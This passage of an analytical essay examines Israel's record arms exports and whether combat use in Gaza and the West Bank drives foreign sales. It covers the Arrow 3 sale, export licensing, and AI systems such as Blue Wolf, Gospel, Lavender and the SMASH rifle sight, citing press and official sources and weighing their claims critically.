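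The largest group, "Missiles, rockets and air defence", is just as hard to interpret because it combines interceptors, which destroy incoming missiles, with weapons that destroy tanks and buildings. None of the groups shows whether the army used a product, or where. Ammunition and armaments, where Israel's Defense Ministry would presumably count the Iron Sting mortar bomb, made up 1 per cent of the total in 2025, or about $0.2 billion from all foreign customers. The ministry itself had committed about that much to Iron Sting in a single order in 2024.

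The regional shares only partly match Loewenstein's cases. Europe took 36 per cent of exports in 2025, Asia and the Pacific 32 per cent, the Middle East and North Africa 15 per cent and North America 13 per cent. Many of the book's examples of repressive customers come from Latin America and Africa, which took 2 per cent each.

### Germany's purchase of Arrow 3

Israel's largest-ever arms sale, of the Arrow 3 missile defence system to Germany, has almost nothing to do with Palestinians. Arrow 3 intercepts long-range ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, and no Palestinian group has missiles of that kind. Germany wanted it as a defence against Russia.

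Germany also chose Arrow 3 before the system had a combat record. The United States, whose consent Israel needed, gave final approval for the sale on 17 August 2023, according to Globes' *Does Israel do enough to control its arms sales?*. Arrow 3 first saw combat in the wars that followed the Hamas attack two months later, according to Breaking Defense's *Israel's defense exports reach record $19 billion in 2025*. Its combat record therefore cannot explain Germany's original decision, though Israel's general reputation for missile defence, which Iron Dome earned partly against rockets from Gaza, may have helped.

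Globes put the price of the Arrow 3 sale to Germany at $3.5 billion, while Fabian (2026), in *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row*, puts it at $4.6 billion and treats the sale as the reason that Europe's share of exports rose sharply to 54 per cent in 2024. On Fabian's figures, Arrow 3 accounted for nearly two thirds of that year's missile and air defence sales. Without it, total exports in 2024 would have been about $10.2 billion, less than in any of the three previous years. It is a little unfair to exclude only one deal, since every year has large ones, but the record in the first full year of the Gaza war depended on a weapon that Germany had chosen before the war.

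In December 2025 Germany agreed to buy more Arrow 3 interceptors and launchers for about $3.1 billion, which Israel Hayom says brought the two deals to about $6.7 billion. By then Israel had used Arrow 3 against missiles from Iran and Yemen, and that combat record may well have influenced the purchase.

### Why sales rose

The ministry's 2026 release contains several explanations for the export figures. Its own text credits the "combat-proven performance of Israeli systems across all theaters of operation". Israel Katz, the defence minister, drew a "clear and unmistakable thread" from the battlefield to the figures, listing Gaza first, then Lebanon, Iran and Yemen. Amir Baram, the director general, also mentioned the army's successes but gave part of the credit to a "deep reform" of the export rules. Yair Kulas, the head of SIBAT, said the data told "a simple story" in which many countries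 had increased their defence budgets and were interested in Israeli industry.

Katz's statement is the strongest official support for the sales claim, and it includes Gaza. But Katz was the minister responsible for the war, so he had reason to present it as good for exports. When the ministry announced record exports for 2022, four months before the Hamas attack, its officials talked mostly about technology, global instability and the Abraham Accords. Eyal Zamir, then the director general, mentioned "operational experience" in passing.

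Baram's reform came too late to explain much of the 2025 record. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025) reports that he approved most of the reform's recommendations only in November 2025. Large arms contracts usually take longer to negotiate than the six weeks then left in the year. A parliamentary committee did not pass the first stage until August 2026, according to *Israel Streamlines Defence Export Licensing Reform* (2026). But the ministry had been loosening its rules for years, and the earlier changes may have contributed to the record.

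The ministry's worry about foreign competition is better evidence for the sales claim. Officials told Fabian that Israel was no longer one of the only suppliers of "combat-proven" weapons, because so many foreign systems had now seen heavy use in Ukraine. Their concern suggests that they think the label matters to buyers. But this is still the sellers' opinion, and it concerns combat in general.

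Kulas's explanation, that budgets abroad have grown, is surely part of the answer, and it resembles Frantzman's view that frightened governments buy what is available. But it does not explain why Israel has gained on at least some exporters facing the same demand. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compares countries by the volume of major weapons they deliver, not by the price of the contracts they sign. Israel ranked ninth in the world in its data for 2022, cited by Globes, with 2.6 per cent of exports. In March 2026 SIPRI ranked Israel seventh, ahead of the United Kingdom for the first time, Arab News reported.

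Combat experience is one possible reason for the growth in Israel's exports, but South Korea's exports have also grown rapidly, and its army has not fought a war since Vietnam. SIPRI has ranked South Korea among the ten largest arms exporters in recent years. In 2022 Poland, rearming after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, ordered South Korean tanks, howitzers and light combat aircraft in South Korea's largest arms export deal up to that time. South Korea had working production lines and could deliver quickly. Its example is harder to reconcile with the claim that combat use drives sales than Machold's examples of Germany, Italy and Spain, because it involves rapid growth and not just high sales. It does not show whether Israel would have sold less without its wars.

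Sellers also pay people to bring them customers. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Aspects of the Ministry of Defense's Supervision and Control* (2025), an official audit, examined the promoters, agents and brokers whom defence companies hire abroad. They were involved in a "significant proportion" of the export deals of 2022 to 2024, and the companies committed to pay them hundreds of millions of dollars. Some are former senior defence officials, and others know the decision-makers in the buying country. The audit did not investigate bribery, but it found that the ministry supervised these arrangements poorly. In one deal that took shape in 2020, ministry staff learned by chance how much the promoter would receive and refused to let the deal proceed on those terms. Some purchases may therefore be better explained by a broker's contacts in government than by events in Gaza.

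The ministry says openly that it wants the income from exports. In the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Outlines Strategic Defense Export Priorities at DECA Annual Conference* (2025), Baram says that the long war has "depleted resources, capabilities, and reserves" and that Israel must therefore "dramatically increase" its exports. In 2026 he said that the budget for building up the army "relies heavily" on them. These statements somewhat support the idea that exports help Israel to keep fighting. But they count against the claim that exports motivate the war, because Baram treats the war as an expense that exports must help to cover.

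### Boycotts and quiet buyers

Some governments have refused to buy Israeli weapons. In 2025 Spain cancelled a purchase of anti-tank missile systems from a subsidiary of an Israeli company, and Slovenia announced a ban on all arms trade with Israel, including transit. The Israeli ministry said that in June 2026 France barred it from sending officials to Eurosatory, the arms fair in Paris, or setting up a national pavilion there.

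These measures have had little visible effect on the export totals. Europe's purchases fell from about $7.9 billion in 2024 to $6.9 billion in 2025, but the Arrow 3 sale had raised the 2024 figure. CTech (2026) reports that officials from many of the governments that criticised Israel privately signed contracts with Israeli companies. Semion Dukhan, who runs the European business of the gunmaker Israel Weapon Industries, told Arab News that his customers included countries that had publicly renounced deals with Israel, but he would not name them. Dukhan has a commercial interest in making boycotts look ineffective, and outsiders cannot check his claim because the ministry does not publish sales by country. The totals also exclude orders that governments considered but never placed.

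These purchases count against a simple version of the sales claim, whatever the reason for them. A government that hides its contract from voters evidently sees the association with Gaza as a liability, even though it may want a weapon that has worked in combat.

### Does Israel ever refuse a sale?

Figures that the lawyer Eitay Mack obtained seem to support Machold's view that Israel will sell to almost anyone. The New Arab, citing *Haaretz*, wrote that Israel had approved all 41 arms deals submitted to it since its export control law took effect in 2007, more than half of them in the last two years.

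Mack's 41 deals are far fewer than the applications handled by DECA, the ministry's licensing agency. Under the 2007 law, which Israel passed after American sanctions over its dealings with China, a company must register as an exporter and obtain one licence to market a product and another to export it. For a specific sale, it must also attach a statement limiting how the buyer may use the system. DECA received 40,000 marketing applications and 8,300 export applications in 2016, according to Globes (2017). Mack's deals must therefore belong to a much smaller class, probably sales so large or sensitive that they needed higher-level approval, so his figures do not show that DECA has approved every licence.

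DECA's own figures do not settle the matter either. At its conference in late 2024, the agency said it had issued 13,497 marketing licences and 5,677 new export licences since October 2023, Israel National News reported. For 2025 it announced that it had "processed" 16,566 marketing applications and 5,770 export applications, but not how many it had turned down. In its latest figures, from November 2026, it again reported applications rather than licences, about 16,000 for marketing and 5,900 for new exports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel targets $20 billion in defense exports by next year*. Dividing the licences issued by the applications processed would not give an approval rate, because the two figures cover different periods.

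The ministry has reportedly refused at least one sale. Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *Israel masked its arms deals to repressive regimes for decades. Here's how* cites a *Haaretz* report that the ministry blocked a sale to Morocco by QuaDream, an Israeli spyware company, which then closed. The same report said a sale of Pegasus to Morocco had also fallen through. Israel seems to have cut the list of countries to which it will openly export spyware, leaving mostly Western democracies, which may be one reason the cyber share has shrunk.

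Racheli Chen, the head of DECA, the Defence Ministry's export control agency, said in 2017 that Israel does not sell weapons to countries that violate human rights. This is hard to believe, given reports of Israeli weapons and surveillance equipment in South Sudan, Myanmar and the Philippines. But Yehoshua Kalisky of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies told Globes that some may have arrived through middlemen. Natalie Davidson, a law scholar at Tel Aviv University, pointed out that the export law does not explicitly mention human rights and that outsiders have "no way to cross-check the data". The ministry replied that it does consider human rights and must consult the Foreign Ministry before granting a licence.

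Davidson also said that the separate marketing licence was a form of control that the United States, Britain, France and Germany do not have. The current reform would remove much of that control. CTech reports that most unclassified products are to move to a single licence, and that the ministry wants to exempt many more countries from the marketing stage and tighten enforcement in return. DECA has already shortened its processing times by dozens of days, and Baram is aiming for more than $20 billion in exports in 2026.

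## AI systems used on Palestinians and AI systems sold abroad

SIBAT's export figures have no product group for artificial intelligence, so they don't show how much of it Israel sells. Individual systems are a better guide to whether AI has followed the pattern Loewenstein describes, from use on Palestinians to sale abroad. The most notorious systems belong to the military, and there seems to be no public record of a foreign government buying any of them. Companies sell more modest systems, many of which help soldiers shoot accurately.

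### Blue Wolf

Blue Wolf is a smartphone app for identifying Palestinians in the West Bank. A soldier photographs someone's face, and the app looks for a match in a database. If it finds one, the screen flashes yellow if the soldier should detain the person, red if the soldier should arrest them immediately, or green if the soldier should let them pass. The Washington Post (2021) based this account on a screenshot and interviews with former soldiers. The soldier still makes the stop, but none of the soldiers the paper quotes mentions overruling the colour.

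In 2020 army units competed to fill the Blue Wolf database, with prizes such as a night off for those who photographed the most Palestinians. One soldier said that children tended to pose, while older women often resisted. Blue Wolf is a reduced version of a larger database, Wolf Pack, which has a profile and a security rating for nearly every Palestinian in the West Bank. According to Amnesty International, a related system, Red Wolf, scans faces at checkpoints in Hebron and adds them to the databases without people's consent. The army told the Washington Post that its routine operations were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve Palestinians' quality of life, but would not discuss its capabilities.

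AnyVision, an Israeli start-up, fits more closely the book's account of technology being used on Palestinians and then sold abroad. In 2019 the army introduced the company's face recognition at the major checkpoints where Palestinians cross into Israel. Microsoft invested in AnyVision that year and later withdrew. The company also had customers abroad, but it is unclear whether it gained them before or after the army began using its technology at the checkpoints.

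### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is a program from Unit 8200 that suggests targets, mainly buildings and other physical objects. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) cites Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes cooperation between the Israeli and American militaries. He said Gospel probably combines phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and seismic sensor readings. A human analyst then decides whether to pass the suggestion on.

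Published figures for Gospel mostly measure how quickly it produces targets, and producing more targets does not necessarily make them more accurate. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked for the government on targeting, estimated that twenty officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, whereas Gospel and related programs could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. The Organization for World Peace's *Israel's Habsora AI system makes war less human* quotes an interview in which Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, gave a much higher figure of 100 new targets a day, compared with 50 a year at times in the past. Kochavi's figure is hard to reconcile with the eleven-day Gaza war of May 2021, when only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck came from Gospel.

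The army says it first used Gospel in operations during that war. Misztal's group found afterwards that the program's training data had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of things analysts had examined and rejected, because the army had not kept them. This biased the training, since the program had little from which to learn what not to target. Misztal hoped the army had since fixed the problem. The episode supports the testing claim in one sense of "testing", because fighting in Gaza exposed a defect that the army could then correct.

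Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the Lavender system processes surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scores almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had 37,000 names.

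The program learns from data on people the army already believes to be militants, then looks for others who resemble them. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) states that it probably uses positive unlabeled learning, in which the training data contain some confirmed cases and many unchecked ones. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, gives examples of traits that could raise a person's score in such a system, including belonging to a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. People displaced by war often change both for ordinary reasons.

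The main dispute is over what humans decide. Abraham's sources said that from about two weeks into the war, officers could adopt Lavender's suggestions without looking at the underlying intelligence. One of them spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls the claim that these systems select targets autonomously "completely false". It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says that an analyst must examine each case independently, an authorised officer must approve the target and a commander must decide on the strike.

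The army's description is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and leaves officers to set a threshold. He also insisted that people make the final decision. Human Rights Watch believes that the machine was Lavender or something built on the same technology. But wartime practice can differ from written rules, and the army has not let outsiders examine its systems (Sylvia, 2025). Nobody outside the army can therefore establish how often analysts did the checks that the rules require.

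Lavender would also be awkward to export because it depends on data from years of surveillance of an entire population. A foreign government that bought the software would still have to collect such data.

### Rifle sights, a trigger and a phone

Smart Shooter, a private company based on an Israeli kibbutz, makes the SMASH rifle sight. The sight's camera and computer mark possible targets with rectangles, and the soldier picks one and pulls the trigger. The rifle fires only when the computer calculates that the bullet will hit. According to the IDF (2023), the first version went into operation in 2018 against the burning kites and balloons that Palestinians were sending over the fence from Gaza. Who Profits, an Israeli research group that tracks companies involved in the occupation, says the sights came into use during that year's mass protests at the fence, but does not say whether soldiers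 aimed them at protesters.

The first known foreign purchase followed the sights' use around Gaza within about a year. US Special Operations Command told The Jerusalem Post that it bought 98 of them in March 2019 to evaluate them (*Israeli-made Smart Shooter system seen in Syria*). The company emphasizes that Israeli use came first. *Ultimately Revolutionizing the World of Small Arms*, a promotional article by Levanon (2023), says that the IDF used the systems before anyone else, "paving the way to armed forces around the world".

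Smart Shooter also makes a remote weapon station. In September 2022 the army mounted one over a checkpoint in Hebron, where it could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint* describes the installation as a pilot. Two months later Associated Press' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* reported the weapons at a refugee camp as well, and the army said it was still testing them. Of all these cases, this is the clearest evidence for the testing claim, because it comes from the army and concerns a weapon for use on crowds under occupation. Defence Blog's *Israel buys more Smart Shooter’s AI-guided weapon station* reports a further Israeli order worth up to $2.5 million, for delivery by the end of 2026, but neither the company nor the army seems to have announced a foreign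 buyer for the crowd-control version.

Arbel, from Israel Weapon Industries (IWI), is a computerised trigger. It senses how the shooter is holding the gun and times each shot after the first for when the barrel points the right way. Whether that counts as AI is debatable. Kotlarski (2024) reported for the defence publication Janes that Israeli troops first used it in Gaza in October 2023. It came to market the next year. In May 2026 an IWI executive told Arab News that more than two dozen countries used it. Arbel fits the sequence best of all these products, although the only evidence for its foreign sales is IWI's own claim.

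The Orion is a rugged phone from a company called ASIO that uses maps and AI to help soldiers plan missions, navigate and respond to threats. ASIO's chief executive said that Israeli army orders had risen by 400 per cent since the war began. He also said that the company had signed a deal with a large American defence firm and was talking to about 20 other countries. Those talks may not lead to sales, and he did not say when the phone was first used.

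| Product | First known use | First known foreign purchase | Known foreign buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMASH rifle sight | 2018, Gaza boundary | March 2019, for evaluation | United States, India, Netherlands, Germany, Australia and others |
| Remote weapon station (crowd control) | 2022, Hebron, as a pilot | None known | None known |
| Arbel trigger | October 2023, Gaza | 2024 or later | Over two dozen countries, according to IWI, which names none |
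| Orion phone | Not public | Undated deal with a US company | Not named |

There is evidence from buyers about their reasons only for the SMASH sight, which they mostly wanted for shooting down drones. ThePrint reported that India's navy chief gave this reason at a press conference shortly before Smart Shooter (2020) announced the contract. The Dutch military ordered an anti-drone version after testing it for a year, according to Lappin (2022). IsraelDefense's *Smart Shooter's SMASH 2000 rifle sight being evaluated by US Army* (2020) describes how the US Army fired thousands of rounds over 11 days in September 2020 at a proving ground in Maryland to compare the sight with its own.

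These buyers did not rely on the army's experience at the Gaza fence, though that experience may have helped the company get its sights into the trials. By 2025 Smart Shooter was advertising the sights as combat-proven in "Operation Iron Swords", Israel's name for the war that began in October 2023. The claim appears in its announcement of a $13 million US Army order, in ASDNews' *SMARTSHOOTER Awarded a $13M US Army Contract for SMASH 2000L* (2025). But the US Army had tested the sight three years before that war.

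All Israel News' *Israeli SMASH system highlights growing US-Israel defense ties* reports another American contract, for $10.7 million, again to counter drones. The Jerusalem Post reports that Australia has bought sights to evaluate for the same purpose. Defence Blog's *Mystery Asian customer buys Israeli-made computerized rifle sights* describes an order from an Asia-Pacific country that the company would not name.

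### Veterans, investors and Microsoft's cloud

Israel's military experience can spread abroad even when the systems themselves are not exported. Sariel published his book on AI targeting in English, under a pen name, so any foreign army could read some of the unit's thinking. The more familiar route is through veterans' start-ups. *Israeli military tech start-ups cash in on two years of war*, Rubin's February 2026 article in the Washington Post, describes Kela, a company that opened in 2024 with employees who had been serving as reservists. They built drones guided through fibre-optic cable to avoid electronic jamming, sent prototypes to troops at the front and pitched them to foreign armies. Kela's president called this "iteration under fire". The company has since partnered with Neros, a Californian drone maker that supplies Ukraine.

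Much of this experience comes from outside the occupied territories. Kela's staff were working on problems they had seen in war zones such as Lebanon. Another company, Robotican, fitted its robots with heat sensors after an Iranian missile hit an Israeli hospital, and Israeli special forces then took the sensors to Gaza, Lebanon and Syria. Rubin attributes the foreign demand to the exploding pagers Israel used against Hezbollah, intelligence operations in Iran, and hostage rescues in Gaza.

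Israeli start-ups raised $15.6 billion in 2025, up from $12 billion the year before, but that total is little help in measuring this indirect trade because it covers the whole technology industry, including companies with no military business. Michal Mor, who runs Smart Shooter, said that Israeli firms get around foreign bans by incorporating in the United States or by sending staff from their American or European offices. Such a company still benefits from its founders' military past, but an export ban aimed at Israel may not apply to it.

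The Israeli military also uses foreign technology. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank in a separate part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The recordings were too large for the military's own servers, and many were held in data centres in the Netherlands. The arrangement followed a 2021 meeting between Sariel and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft said it had not known what the unit was storing.

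Microsoft ordered a review, and on 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Defense Ministry. The review did not examine the customer's data, but Microsoft's business records supported parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

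The affair supports Machold's point that Israel's high technology depends on Western suppliers, but it gives less reason to share his hope that cutting off those suppliers would work. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

### What combat can prove about accuracy

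Combat can show fairly quickly whether a rifle sight works against drones, because soldiers can see whether the drone falls. The army says that one battalion used the SMASH sight to shoot down seven explosive-carrying drones within seconds. It also says that the sight quadruples a soldier's chance of hitting a moving target, but gives no details of the measurement. The trials in Maryland are a better source for such a figure.

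A system that identifies militants is much harder to judge, because a bomb can destroy the intended house whether or not the man inside belonged to Hamas. Someone has to check afterwards whether he did, ideally someone who did not choose the target.

Lavender's reported accuracy of 90 per cent leaves much unknown. Abraham's sources said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. Ynetnews gives the same account, but its wording is so close to Abraham's that it is probably not a second source. If 10 per cent of the people on a list of 37,000 were there by mistake, 3,700 people were wrongly listed. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone could put the true number of mistakes anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000.

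Even that range holds only if the sample resembled the final list, which it may not have. One officer said that when targets ran short, the army lowered the score it required, and that the system then began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". If the people who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted those workers as correctly identified.

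The percentage also depends on the denominator. About 2.25 million people in Gaza were not militants, and 3,700 is less than 0.2 per cent of them. A salesman could therefore use the same results to truthfully advertise a system that correctly passed over more than 99.8 per cent of civilians, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from that figure about whether to trust a name on the list. Neither percentage includes the relatives and neighbours who died when the army bombed targets in their homes.

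Checking who died in the strikes would settle some of this. In earlier wars, intelligence officers checked whether a strike had killed its target and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said that in this war the army dropped those checks for junior militants to save time, so it often did not know whether it had killed its target. The army maintains that it assesses each target and the expected harm to civilians individually, but an assessment before a strike cannot replace a check afterwards. Thousands of strikes may have improved the software in ways that only the army can see, but they have not produced an error rate that a foreign buyer could check.

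### The fence on 7 October

The Gaza fence was among the most closely watched boundaries in the world, with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas used cheap drones to drop explosives on cameras, communications masts and the guns, and broke through the fence in dozens of places. The attackers killed about 1,200 people.

Some of the failure was human. Soldiers who watched the cameras had reported Hamas rehearsing for an attack, and the New York Times found that Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed plan of it more than a year earlier. Officers did not believe Hamas could carry it out. The equipment had therefore provided some warning before Hamas disabled it. But senior officers have argued over whether the military's concentration on AI weakened its intelligence work, according to The Jerusalem Post. Buyers of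 surveillance systems need to know about both human and technical failures, and they cannot learn about either from the label "battle-tested".

The failure does not seem to have deterred foreign buyers, whose orders for Israeli observation equipment jumped in 2025. The attack also increased demand within Israel. Hagai Balshai, who founded Robotican, told Rubin that it had made the army aware of what private technology companies could offer, and that afterwards "every commander needed a drone to go in".
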